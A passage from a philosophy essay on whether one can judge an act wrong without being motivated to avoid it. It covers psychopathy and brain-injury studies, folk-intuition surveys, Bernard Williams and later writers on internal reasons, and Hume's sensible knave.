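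Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They counted an answer as unusual if it favored sacrificing one person to save several, or put self-interest ahead of moral principle. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was .14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. The correlation was .18 in published studies and .03, indistinguishable from zero, in unpublished ones. Marshall and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people do not have a pronounced, overarching moral deficit. They mention indifference as one possible explanation, along with poor measures and differences among psychopathic traits.

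Most of these participants were not criminals. Fewer than 400 came from prisons and other forensic settings. The rest were mainly students and members of the public, many of whom had filled in a questionnaire about their own personality. The results are therefore better evidence about somewhat callous undergraduates than about the men Blair tested.

A smaller analysis in the same paper is more relevant to whether psychopathic people care about morality. It covered six studies that asked people which considerations matter to them when they judge right and wrong. More psychopathic people gave less weight to whether someone was harmed (a correlation of −.26) and to fairness (−.17). They also gave less weight to purity and authority. Correlations of this size are consistent with everyone in the sample caring about harm, some less than others, and even a little concern would satisfy most judgment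 internalists.

Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, came closer to finding the amoralist's pattern. They asked 102 students what they would do in a dilemma and whether it would be acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would choose but not in what they judged acceptable. This suggests that judgment and choice can diverge to some degree, but it falls far short of showing that any student's judgments had no effect on him.

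People high in psychopathy may also disagree with everyone else about what is acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of newer research on dilemmas, describes an online study in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. Psychopathy seemed to be associated with differences in both people's understanding of society's standards and their own standards. Someone who has looser standards and lives by them is not an amoralist. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, different psychopathic traits also push people's answers to dilemmas in opposite directions, so a single total score can hide their effects.

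Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths warned in *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017) that philosophers had built arguments on a selective reading of this mixed literature. A philosopher who thinks that psychopaths don't understand morality can cite Blair's ten men, and one who thinks that they understand it but don't care can cite Cima's fourteen. Neither group is large enough to show what psychopaths in general are like, if they form a single type at all.

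### What Nichols concluded from psychopaths

The philosopher Shaun Nichols made the most ambitious use of these findings in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). He used "moral rationalism" for two theses. The first, about psychology, is that our capacity for moral judgment comes from our capacity to reason. The second, about concepts, is that a rational person who judges an act right must be motivated to do it, a view Michael Smith holds. Neither is the same as the rationalist claim among the four claims, that moral requirements always come with reasons.

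Nichols used Blair's work against the first thesis:

1. Psychopaths' moral judgments are abnormal, because they don't separate moral from conventional wrongs.
2. Their reasoning is not defective in any way that would explain this.
3. Their emotions are defective, since they respond weakly to signs that other people are in distress.
4. So normal moral judgment depends on emotion and not on reason alone.

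Heidi Maibom (2005) rejected the second step, arguing that psychopaths do reason badly about what to do, for instance by sticking with plans that have stopped working. Aharoni and his colleagues' findings now make the first step look doubtful too.

Nichols's evidence against the second thesis is a survey of 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has hurt and killed people for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but that he doesn't care. Asked whether John really understands that it is wrong, 85% of the students said yes. Nichols inferred that ordinary people have no trouble with the idea of a rational amoralist.

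Nichols's two arguments are hard to combine. If Blair is right, real psychopaths have a poor grasp of moral wrongness, and an internalist can say that they don't make genuine moral judgments. If Cima's group is right, psychopaths' moral judgments are normal, so they may be genuine amoralists, but then Nichols has no abnormality to trace to their emotions. He can fairly answer that his survey was about our concept of a moral judgment, not about actual psychopaths, but then the research on psychopaths doesn't support his survey.

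The quality of psychopaths' reasoning still bears on the indifference claim. Smith rejects this claim because he expects sound deliberation to lead everyone to the same desires. Intelligent, clear-headed people who thought carefully about their victims and remained unmoved would be some evidence against him. The evidence would not be conclusive, because he could reply that their deliberation was incomplete, and no experiment has tested prisoners who had deliberated ideally.

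### Patients with frontal damage

An internalist can suspect that a psychopath never learned what "wrong" means. That is harder to believe of someone who grew up normally and was injured as an adult. Damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, can leave people's intelligence intact while their behavior deteriorates. Neurologists call this acquired sociopathy. The best-known patient, EVR, had a brain tumor removed at 35. He then lost his savings in a reckless business venture and got divorced twice, yet he still gave sophisticated answers to hypothetical moral problems. Most people sweat very slightly when they look at disturbing pictures, but patients like him tend not to.

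Adina Roskies (2003), in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?*, argued that such patients are counterexamples to judgment internalism. They mastered moral language before the injury, remember what they learned and apply it correctly, but their conduct and missing skin responses indicate that their moral judgments no longer motivate them. Roskies accepts that moral judgment and motivation usually go together. *Internalism and modal strength* quotes her as saying that the brain areas involved in moral judgment "normally send their output to areas involved in affect". However, she argues that the connection isn't necessary, because an injury can cut it.

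Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) replied that the patients' troubles don't show a loss of *moral* motivation. A man who ruins himself with a foolish investment has trouble making decisions generally, including ones about his own interests. They also distinguished between answering a question about an imaginary person and judging "I ought to do this" at the moment of choice. Internalism is about the second kind of judgment, but the laboratory tests measured the first. EVR might know that one ought to keep a promise without ever judging that he ought to keep this one today.

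The distinction is important, but internalists assume the link they want to defend if their only evidence that EVR didn't think "I ought to" is that he wasn't motivated. They do better to question the evidence that he lacked motivation. Skin conductance measures arousal, and people often do what they think they should without measurable arousal. Roskies's argument also needs patients with no moral motivation at all, and a man who gives in to every impulse may have a weak moral motive that is always outweighed.

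Smith's conditional internalism is safer still, since he can say that brain damage has made these patients practically irrational. EVR is plausibly irrational by anyone's standards, because he kept wrecking his own plans. That also makes him a poor model of the man with the deposit, who manages his affairs well and keeps the money on purpose.

### Asking people who are not philosophers

Surveys like Nichols's ask a different sort of question. Philosophers who disagree about whether Patrick really thinks he ought to help may each be influenced by a favorite theory, so it makes sense to ask people who don't have one.

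Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, gave short scenarios to 176 people, almost all of them students. In the simplest one, Anna watches a television program about a famine in Sudan and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. Asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give some, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% both when the scenario added that she was mentally healthy and when it added that she was deeply depressed. This is a problem for conditional internalism, which predicts that people will credit the depressed Anna with a moral judgment but not the healthy one. In a follow-up study, 81% accepted the possibility of a whole society whose members think they are morally required to do various things and are never moved to do any of them. James Lenman considered a very similar story, about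 the planet Amorality, preposterous.

The psychopathy case was the exception, as only 42% of participants said that a psychopathic Anna could think she was required to give. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that many participants believed a person without empathy can't make moral judgments, whether or not she is motivated.

Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) got more internalist results in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, although Strandberg and Björklund were both on the team. They first repeated Nichols's survey word for word with 93 people, and only 48% said that John really understands that hurting people is wrong. They then wrote new scenarios. In the main one, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, but if she picks the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classifies not picking it as "morally wrong", but she has no impulse at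 all to pick it and tells the cashier she doesn't care which she gets. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference, and asked some participants whether she *understands* that her choice is wrong and others whether she *believes* it. In a comparison version, she does feel some motivation. The groups ranged from 33 to 88 people.

| What participants read about Anna | Said she understands | Said she believes |
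|---|---|---|
| She hesitates, chooses the phone she likes better and feels guilty | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| No explanation for her indifference | 55% | 36% |
| She calls acts "wrong" only because other people do | 51% | 45% |

People were much readier to say that the unfeeling Anna understands than that she believes, so part of the disagreement with Nichols comes from his choice of word. They were also less ready to say that she believes when nothing explained why she was unmoved. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume moral judgments come with motivation unless something blocks it, roughly as a conditional internalist would say. However, the difference between the answers about the unfeeling Anna and the unexplained one was small enough to be chance.

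They are also suspicious of the answers from people who said that the unfeeling Anna believes her choice is wrong. Nearly as many said the same of the Anna who merely goes by what others call wrong, and hardly any philosopher would say that she makes a real moral judgment. So some people who answered yes may have been using "believes" loosely. But the wording of their scenarios may have encouraged the no answers. The scenarios put "morally wrong" in quotation marks whenever they describe what Anna thinks, which is how a writer would hint that she doesn't quite mean it.

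The wording probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys. Strandberg and Björklund asked what *could* be the case, and a participant might say yes only because nothing in the story rules it out. The other team asked whether Anna does believe it. The first question is closer to the philosophical dispute, which is about possibility, but the second is easier to understand.

Surveys of how people use phrases like "thinks it is wrong" provide evidence against internalists who say the necessary link is part of what such phrases ordinarily mean. This evidence matters less to internalists who think moral judgment is a psychological state whose nature we have to discover. Usage also varies, and experts are no more united. Björnsson and colleagues cite a PhilPapers survey of 102 specialists in metaethics, in which 45 leaned toward internalism and 37 toward externalism.

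Even if everyone agreed not to call Anna's state a moral belief, she would still sort acts much as other people do, know what they would say about her and take whichever phone was nearer. Whatever we call her state, we could still ask whether $20 for starving children was a reason for her to pick the left phone.

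## Reasons that depend on what a person cares about

A reasons internalist would say that whether Anna has a reason to pick the left phone depends on Anna. She can have one even if she feels no impulse to pick it now, as long as thinking the matter through without mistakes would make her want to. If no amount of such thinking would, she has no reason to pick it. Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979) is the classic statement of this view, and most later writers on the subject respond to it. The view's implications for Anna, or for the man with the deposit, depend on what counts as thinking the matter through.

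### Gin, petrol and the motivational set

Williams thinks it is too simple to say that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires, because a desire can depend on a mistake. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is holding a bottle of petrol that he believes to be gin. If he mixed it with tonic and drank it, his desire and his belief would explain why, but it would be odd to say that he has a reason to drink it, since he only thinks he has one. So a desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person mistakenly thinks the act would satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If the next bottle on the shelf does contain gin, the man has a reason to pour from that one, whatever he thinks is in it.

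Williams uses the term "subjective motivational set" for everything in a person that can move them to act. It includes desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction, many of which have nothing to do with self-interest. According to Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, Williams came to prefer the formulation that a person has a reason to do something only if there is "a sound deliberative route" to doing it from their motivational set.

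Williams describes deliberation as much more than finding means to ends. People can work out how to fit in two projects by doing one first, or decide which of two conflicting loyalties matters more to them. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would be entertaining. Deliberation can also remove a desire, when a person discovers that it depended on a false belief or first properly imagines what satisfying it would be like. Imagination can also produce new desires.

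The man with the deposit could therefore have a reason to return the money without knowing it. If he still had some loyalty to his dead friend, he might ask himself what that loyalty involves and decide that it includes doing what the friend trusted him to do. Or perhaps he has never pictured the heirs going without things they need, and if he did, he would find that he couldn't enjoy the car. We can stipulate that he has no such loyalty and that picturing the heirs wouldn't bother him, but these are strong assumptions.

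Williams similarly argues that someone who needs medicine but has no interest in getting it has no reason to take it, provided that the lack of interest doesn't rest on a false belief and no deliberation could change it. But we seldom know that both conditions hold. When we insist that such a person has a reason anyway, we may be thinking that at some level he must want to be well.

Internalism can sound self-absorbed because it ties a person's reasons to their motivational set, while someone who hands over a deposit normally thinks about the heirs, not his own motives. Queloz replies that Williams was explaining what makes it true that a person has a reason, not proposing a test for people to use when deciding what to do. Just as we need eyes to see but don't see them when we look at things, a generous woman may have a reason to return the money because of her generosity, yet when she deliberates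 she need only think that the heirs need it.

### What Owen Wingrave's family told him

Williams's example of an external reason comes from a story by Henry James. All of Owen Wingrave's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family tells him that he must join the army too. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however long he deliberated. Even if his family learned this, they would still think that the family's military tradition is a reason for him to enlist.

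Owen's case is a convenient example for an internalist because most readers sympathize with him. Few will take the side of the man with the deposit. But if he is as indifferent as we have supposed, anyone who tells him that the heirs' need is a reason to return the money is also making an external claim. Williams's argument does not depend on whether the demand is a good one.

Philosophers usually reconstruct the argument like this:

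1. Something is a reason for a person to act only if it could move that person to act. People sometimes act for reasons, and when they do, their reasons help to explain what they did.
2. It could move the person only if something in the person's motivational set would enable it to.
3. An external reason would be one that nothing in the person's motivational set connects with.
4. So there are no external reasons.

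Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, distinguishes four versions of this argument and finds serious faults in all of them. The main difficulty is the meaning of "could". It may mean that the consideration would move the person if he were fully rational. Many defenders of external reasons accept step 1 on that reading, but can then reject step 2. Perhaps any fully rational person would care about the heirs, and the man with the deposit is not fully rational because he doesn't.

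"Could" may instead mean that the consideration would move the person if he deliberated soundly from what he cares about now. This makes step 2 easier to accept, but the externalist then denies step 1. Most people who think the heirs' need is a reason for the man to return the money don't think it would stop being one if he couldn't reason his way to caring.

Step 2 is also doubtful on this second meaning if a motivational set contains only desires and similar states. Finlay quotes R. Jay Wallace's objection that we can't know in advance what causes what, so we have no general reason to suppose that reflection by itself never produces a new motive. Williams might reply that the set includes every disposition to respond to a belief. That would make step 2 trivially true, and the argument would depend entirely on step 1.

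### Finlay's rival reading

Finlay thinks that Williams never meant to give this argument. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that we justify an action and explain it in the same way, by citing the beliefs and desires that caused it. The petrol case is a problem for Davidson, because the man's belief and desire explain his drinking without justifying it. On Finlay's reading, Williams repaired the theory by changing what a reason explains. It explains what a person would be moved to do if he made no mistakes, which may differ from what he actually does. The argument then goes as follows:

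1. To call something a reason for a person to act is to say that it explains why that person would be moved to act if he deliberated soundly.
2. It is a reason *for him* only if he could come to recognize it as such an explanation by deliberating.
3. An external reason would have to explain why he would be moved whatever his motivational set contained.
4. Nothing can explain why a person would be moved to act without any reference to that person's psychology.
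5. So no claim that someone has an external reason is true.

According to Finlay, step 1 mentions sound deliberation rather than, for example, moral concern because we usually tell people about their reasons in order to influence them. Telling an amoralist that she would do the right thing if she cared about morality would put no pressure on her, but telling her that she would do it if she got her facts and reasoning right might, because anyone trying to make a decision wants to get those right.

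Finlay's reading also makes sense of a reply that Williams considers. Suppose Owen comes to believe that his family's tradition is a reason to enlist, and this belief moves him to enlist. Defenders of external reasons have thought that such a case answers Williams, since an external reason has led someone to act. Williams grants that the belief could move Owen, but asks what would make it true. If the tradition itself would never have moved Owen, the fact that he acted on the belief doesn't show that the belief is true. He might just as well have come to believe that the color of his uncle's hat was a reason to enlist, and acted on that.

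Step 1 is the weakest point, as both Finlay and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledge. Even if every reason is an explanation, a reason to return the money might explain why returning it would be good, not why anyone would return it. The heirs' need explains why it would be good for them to have the money, even if nothing could persuade the man to hand it over. That may not be enough to make their need a reason for him, but an internalist has to show why it isn't.

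### How far deliberation could take him

Whichever argument Williams intended, the man's reasons depend on where sound deliberation could lead him. Williams sets no precise limit on what counts as deliberation, because he thinks that rational thought shades into inspiration and conversion and that a theory of reasons should preserve this vagueness. For some people, then, there may be no definite answer to whether they have a reason to return a deposit. But the deliberation has to start from what the person already cares about. If a eulogy for the friend made the man weep and hand over the money, it wouldn't follow that he had a reason to do so the day before. And if even deliberation in the broadest sense would leave him unmoved, then on Williams's view he has no reason to return the money.

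In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Christine Korsgaard argued that nobody could reach such a verdict without first deciding what reason demands. She distinguished two kinds of doubt. Content skepticism is doubt about whether reason alone can tell us what to do, beyond how to get what we already want. Motivational skepticism is doubt about whether reason alone can move us to act. Hume and Williams seem to base their content skepticism on motivational skepticism, arguing that a demand of reason that can't move a person gives that person no reason to act.

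Korsgaard agrees that reasons must be able to move people, but only insofar as those people are rational. Even a reason that depends on a desire can fail to move someone, as when a person knows an easy and certain way to get what she wants and still doesn't take it. Korsgaard calls this "true irrationality". We don't conclude that this person had no reason to take it, so we can't conclude that a man has no reason to return a deposit just because he isn't moved to. To tell whether he lacks a reason or is irrational, we have to know whether reason requires people to return deposits, which is a question about the content of rational requirements.

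Korsgaard replies to Williams that every rational being's motivational set might include a capacity to be moved by reason itself. There would then be a sound route from everyone's motivational set to whatever reason demanded. Williams later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with her paper. This is consistent with his view, because he had only said that a route must exist. If Korsgaard is right, she can reject the indifference claim without giving up reasons internalism. Her 1986 paper doesn't establish that reason demands the return of deposits, but in later work she tried to derive moral demands from the nature of agency.

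Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, objects that Christine Korsgaard has not explained how reason could move anybody. When reasons fail to move us, she expects a psychological explanation, such as grief or illness. When they succeed, she thinks being rational is explanation enough, just as it explains why a rational person believes the conclusion of a good argument. Russell replies that acting on a reason involves moving the body, while believing a conclusion does not. If a flame fails to light a damp log, we can ask what went wrong, but we can also ask how flames make anything burn. Someone who traces motivation to desires has at least identified a source for it.

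Russell is right that something remains unexplained, but it doesn't follow that reason can't move us. Humeans leave something similar unexplained. Korsgaard points out, in a passage Russell quotes, that we can imagine beings who work out the means to their ends and are never moved to take them. Wanting an end doesn't by itself explain why we differ from such beings. So the man's indifference doesn't prove that he has no reason to return the money, though it doesn't support his having one either.

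### Would everyone end up wanting the same things?

Michael Smith tries to say more about where ideal deliberation ends. He ties our reasons to what our fully rational selves, after such deliberation, would want our actual selves to do, because the two may face different situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he might smash the winner's face with his racket if he went over to shake hands. A fully rational version of him would not be angry and would shake hands, but would advise the actual player to keep away.

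The advice a fully rational version of the man with the deposit would give depends on whether this version still wants only the car. Smith thinks the rational version would not, because Smith expects all fully rational people to converge on the same desires. In *The Moral Problem*, he supports this by arguing that people who once disagreed deeply, for instance about slavery, have come to agree, and that where disagreement persists, we can often point to someone who has reasoned badly or refused to reason at all.

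This evidence doesn't refute Richard Joyce, who expects people's final desires to depend on the ones they started with. Most people who changed their minds about slavery presumably already had some concern for other people, and the arguments appealed to it. Agreement among people who care about others is weak evidence of what someone who doesn't care about them would end up wanting. Smith thinks our idea of a moral requirement presupposes that people's desires would converge, so if they would not, he would have to agree with Joyce that nothing is morally required.

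Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses an extreme case from Allan Gibbard, who imagined a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula is ideally coherent: he knows all the relevant facts, never reasons badly and has no desires that conflict with his aim. If Smith is right, deliberation should lead him to abandon this aim, but it is hard to see at what point. More information won't change his mind, since a more vivid idea of his victims' pain will only please him more. Adding a concern for his victims would make his desires less coherent.

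Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people. She suggests that her conclusion sounds absurd partly because a perfectly coherent Caligula would be quite unlike anyone we have met, which makes him hard to imagine properly. Real people who are cruel nearly always also care about things that conflict with their cruelty, so an internalist can often say that they have reason to stop. Many philosophers still find it incredible that Caligula has no reason to spare his victims, and conclude that reasons can't depend on what people care about.

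The case is imaginary, and Smith could insist that Caligula must be making a mistake. But then Smith should be able to say what the mistake is. He can't just say that Caligula doesn't care about other people, because sound deliberation was supposed to show Caligula why he should care about them.

The man with the deposit is a much more ordinary person, and he would presumably be furious if somebody kept money that belonged to him. But he can consistently mind losing his own money and not mind when other people lose theirs. He would be inconsistent if he objected to being cheated on the grounds that cheating is unfair, but then he would already care about fairness. Smith needs to find something in the man's desires that would lead him to care about fairness in the first place, and nothing in the description of the case suggests what it could be.

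### Can a wish for a car be enough?

Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), defends a different kind of internalism, on which the man might have a reason to return the money even if he never comes to care about the heirs. Schroeder starts from the fact that many reasons depend on desires. In the encyclopedia's example, one person wants chocolate ice cream and another wants strawberry, so they have reasons to buy different flavors. It would be simplest if all reasons worked this way. Critics reply that the two people may share a more basic reason to get what they would enjoy, and that this reason need not depend on a desire.

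On Schroeder's theory, something is a reason for you to act if it helps to explain why the act would promote something you want. The reason need not be one that would motivate you if you deliberated soundly. He suggests that some acts promote so many different ends that everyone has a reason to do them, whatever they want. For example, true beliefs are useful for almost any purpose, so almost any desire could support a reason to seek the truth. If almost any desire likewise supported a reason to help people in need, then the man's wish for a car would give him a reason to return the money.

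This would remove the contradiction among the four claims even if Schroeder agreed that no deliberation would make the man care about the heirs. The argument also assumed that nothing else the man cares about gives him a reason to return the money, and Schroeder would deny that such a person is possible. Finlay points out that this kind of theory bases reasons on desires but still counts as external on his own reading of Williams, because we could know that the man had the reason without knowing anything in particular about what he wants.

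It is hard to see how returning the money would help the man get a car, since he could buy one tomorrow if he kept it. Schroeder can say that an act promotes an end if it makes the end even slightly more likely, and the heirs might turn out to be useful friends. But according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any set of desires would support all the moral reasons we think people have. Examples include keeping promises to people who can't retaliate, and confessing to a crime for which someone else has already been convicted. The deposit is a similar case, because the friend is dead and the heirs don't know the money exists.

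Even if Schroeder can find a connection, it seems to be the wrong one. The heirs' need ought to count because of what happens to *them*, and it would be strange if it counted for the man only because he wants a car. Schroeder answers that the reason is the heirs' need for the money, and the man's desire is a background condition that explains why their need is a reason for him. He doesn't have to think about the car when he thinks about them, just as Queloz's generous person doesn't have to think about her generosity. This deals with the worry about what the man should be thinking, but it is just as strange that the heirs' claim on him should depend on his wanting something for himself. Schroeder could add that the claim doesn't depend on any particular desire, since the man would have the same reason if he wanted a boat.

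The reason might also be far too weak. If a reason's weight depended on how strong the desire is and how much the act would promote it, a tiny chance of befriending a useful heir would weigh almost nothing against 10,000 in cash. Schroeder rejects this way of weighing reasons. He thinks a reason's weight is the weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, which depends on further reasons for giving it more or less. But those further reasons must also depend on desires. To show that the man ought to return the money, Schroeder would have to show that practically any set of desires supports giving a great deal of weight to a stranger's need, which is much harder than showing that it supports some faint reason to help.

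### What an internalist can tell him

Suppose deliberation would not change the man and Schroeder's reason is absent or negligible. Williams would still allow us to tell him that he is selfish and inconsiderate, and that it would be much better if he gave the heirs their money. Those things can be true whatever he cares about. Whether he is also morally *required* to give it back is a further question, and an internalist who says he is must reject moral rationalism.

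We may also tell him that he has a reason to return the money if we suspect that he isn't as indifferent as he seems. Williams thinks that many apparently external claims are really hopeful guesses of this kind. We might be right, and we might find out by asking the man to remember his friend. But if we are sure that he has no loyalty or sympathy to appeal to and still insist that he has a reason, Williams thinks we are bluffing, because we are hinting that he is irrational but can't say how. Williams writes, "The trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality."

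The man's lack of a reason does not affect anyone else's reasons. People who care about fairness have reasons to teach their children to care about it, and Williams thinks it is rational for a society to bring people up this way. If the man had grown up caring about fairness, the heirs' need could have been a reason for him to return the money.

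## Hume and the person who lacks moral feeling

Williams called the simple theory that ties reasons directly to desires "sub-Humean" because he thought David Hume's own view was more complicated. In 1751 Hume took up the most troublesome case for such theories, a clever man who feels no reluctance to cheat, and conceded that it would be hard to find an answer that would satisfy the man.

### Where ends come from

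In the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason can only work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discover facts, especially about what causes what. Neither sort of discovery moves anyone who has no interest in the result, so he concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume means much more by "passions" than violent emotions. Charles Pigden argues in *A 'Sensible Knave'?* that the doctrine is plausible only if some passions are dispositions to acquire desires. Kindness to children is one of Hume's examples. A kind man doesn't usually want to maximize the welfare of children, but when he meets a lost child, he comes to want to help. So the man with the deposit might have a passion that favors the heirs even though he has no desire to help them now.

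Hume thinks a passion can be unreasonable only if it involves a mistake, much as in Williams's petrol case. Either it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or it leads someone to choose means that won't work. The man's wish for a car has neither fault, since cars exist and the money will buy one. Hume also thinks we can't ask for a reason behind every desire. He imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume thinks it absurd to expect one.

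The rationalists of Hume's time expected more from reason than he did. John Balguy asked his readers to imagine people with no compassion or benevolence, and thought they might still help someone in distress "merely from the reason of the thing". Francis Hutcheson, whose view Hume largely shared, replied that nobody can intend an end without some desire or affection. If Hutcheson was right, Balguy's people could understand that someone was in distress and still have no reason of their own to help. Aristotle would have objected that a person's ends can themselves be mistaken, but on Hume's theory the man with the deposit has made no mistake unless some other passion favors the heirs.

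### The particle of the dove

Hume thinks nearly everyone does have such a passion. In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he refuses to say how selfish people are on the whole, because the evidence is scattered and both sides can interpret it as they like. He asks us to grant only that there is "some particle of the dove, kneaded into our frame", along with elements of the wolf and the serpent. This benevolence may be too weak to move "even a hand or finger of our body", but it will still make us prefer what is useful to mankind over what is harmful when everything else is equal. Hume thinks this preference is enough to give us a distinction between virtue and vice.

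Hume argues that stronger passions, such as ambition, can't be the basis of shared moral judgments, because they set different people on different objects. A general's victory satisfies his ambition and frustrates his rival's. Ambition and vanity also leave out most of mankind, since few people ever help or hinder us. What Hume calls the feeling of humanity is much the same in everyone and extends to everyone. We dislike hearing about a tyrant in a distant country or century, though he can do nothing to us. Hume also sees this difference in how we talk. A man who calls someone his enemy is speaking for himself, but if he calls him vicious or depraved, he expects his listeners to agree, and so he has to take up a point of view he shares with them.

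This is a claim about what people are like. Hume says we will never be wholly indifferent to the public good "while the human heart is compounded of the same elements as at present", which implies the heart could have had other elements. Someone born without moral feeling would be very unusual, but he would not have reasoned badly. So Hume could doubt that there are any complete amoralists and still accept the indifference claim, which requires only that there could be one.

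Hume also isn't entirely firm on whether everyone has moral feeling. He writes that the sentiment makes "every man, or most men" agree. His essay "The Sceptic" describes a person so callous that he has no relish for virtue and no sympathy for others, and says philosophy can't cure him. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) warns that the speaker isn't simply Hume, who wrote the essay as one of four on different schools' ideas of happiness. In the research on psychopathic traits, more callous people gave less weight to harm. That fits a moral feeling that varies in strength, but it doesn't tell us whether anyone has none.

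Even if the man with the deposit has his particle of the dove, it may not be enough to make him return the money to the heirs. If his only other option were to throw the money into the sea, he would give it to them. But he wants a car, so everything else isn't equal. An internalist could say that his faint humanity gives him a weak reason to return the money.

### What Hume says to the knave

Hume introduces the knave while trying to show that our duties are "the true interest of each individual". Most virtues give him little trouble. Nobody needs an argument for good manners, and being generous leaves us no poorer than spending the money on something else. Kind feelings are also pleasant and win us goodwill. The exception is justice, by which Hume means mainly respecting property and keeping promises. Here, he says, a man "taking things in a certain light" may often seem to lose by his integrity.

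Hume then introduces the sensible knave, where "sensible" means intelligent and level-headed. The knave grants that no society could survive without a regard for property, but he thinks some dishonest acts will add considerably to his fortune without doing society much damage. He accepts "honesty is the best policy" as a good general rule with many exceptions, and thinks the wisest man is the one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

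We can't answer the knave by asking what would happen if everyone cheated, because he knows that not everyone will. We also can't tell him that he sets a bad example, because, as Pigden points out, he cheats in secret. The man with the deposit could adopt the knave's maxim unchanged. He might return borrowed books, pay his debts and keep every promise that anyone could check, and still keep the 10,000.

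Hume first concedes that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that will seem convincing to him. If the man's heart doesn't rebel against such maxims, and he feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy, he has lost "a considerable motive to virtue". Hume expects such a man to act as he thinks, but doesn't accuse him of a mistake.

Hume's next two sentences are about people other than the knave. He says that "ingenuous natures" dislike treachery too strongly for any prospect of money to outweigh it. Pigden finds this close to a tautology, because an ingenuous nature seems to be one that cares more about doing right than about money. Hume adds that happiness requires peace of mind, consciousness of integrity and a satisfactory review of one's own conduct, and that every honest man who feels their importance will cherish them. But a knave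 can also review his conduct with satisfaction if he checks only whether he was caught. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* rightly points out that the question is whether to have a conscience at all, so learning how to avoid hurting one we already have doesn't help.

Hume then warns about exposure. Honest people often have the satisfaction of seeing knaves "betrayed by their own maxims". A knave means to cheat moderately and in secret, but he gives in to a tempting opportunity and loses his reputation and everyone's trust for good. This is the only consideration that appeals directly to the knave, who needs other people's trust as much as anybody. It is also stronger than it looks, because it applies to his general policy as well as to any single theft. Someone who looks for exceptions will sometimes think he has found one when he hasn't, a risk the honest man never runs. But the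 knave can reply by cheating only when he is certain of getting away with it, and the unrecorded deposit is about as safe an opportunity as he could find.

Hume finally supposes that the knaves are never caught. Even so, he says, the honest man will see that they are "the greatest dupes", because they have given up the enjoyment of a good character, "with themselves at least", for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He adds that our natural needs are few, and that the feverish amusements of luxury cannot compare with the free pleasures of conversation, study, health, natural beauty and, above all, peaceful reflection on one's own conduct.

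Some of this could persuade a knave. If he enjoys talking to friends more than driving an expensive car, he has less use for the 10,000 than he thought, and he doesn't need to take even a small risk to get it. But dishonest people can enjoy most of the pleasures on Hume's list, and the money could pay for a year off work to study. Only the peaceful reflection requires honesty, and it also requires a conscience. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* reads the passage as an argument that a life of modest wealth and intellectual cultivation is more pleasant and more secure. It notes that, on Hume's own view, what makes people happy depends on their temperament, so the argument can't apply to everyone.

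The article concludes that the argument fails, that Hume knew this, and that he offered the argument because it is generally true and benefits society. Earlier in the same section of the *Enquiry*, Hume asks why anyone would publish a truth that harms society. That makes the suggestion plausible, but he is just as likely to have been honest about the limits of what he could prove, since he admits them explicitly.

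Other interpreters defend him. Annette Baier thinks Hume's reply is exactly what it should be. She argues that there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose between the knave's idea of his interest and the honest man's, and that a person's true interest depends on that person's values. This probably best describes where Hume's argument ends up, but it means that he hasn't kept his promise about "each individual". Gerald Postema thinks Hume has a stronger reply, that people need others to confirm their sense of who they are, and the knave can't get this confirmation because he always has something to hide. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* objects that successful hypocrites don't break down.

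Just before introducing the knave, Hume makes another argument that bears on him, though it is about kindness rather than justice. If a man could redesign his own character and choose which desires to build his happiness on, Hume thinks he would do well to choose benevolence, which is agreeable in itself and makes others wish him well. A knave might accept this and wish he were kinder, as someone might wish he enjoyed opera, but wishing isn't enough to make him kinder. Hume remarks that people fall short in their duty to society not because they don't want to be generous and humane, but "because they do not feel themselves such".

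### Critics who wanted a better answer

Many of Hume's contemporaries thought that a moral philosopher ought to prove that virtue is rational, and Pigden collects some of their complaints about the knave. William Paley (1785) told his readers to ask, after reading this part of the *Enquiry*, whether its motives would restrain anyone from lust, revenge or avarice. He thought they would see the need for "additional sanctions", meaning rewards and punishments after death. William Belsham (1789) described the feelings Hume relied on as accidental and variable, and thought that removing belief in a future life would be as dangerous as abolishing the criminal law.

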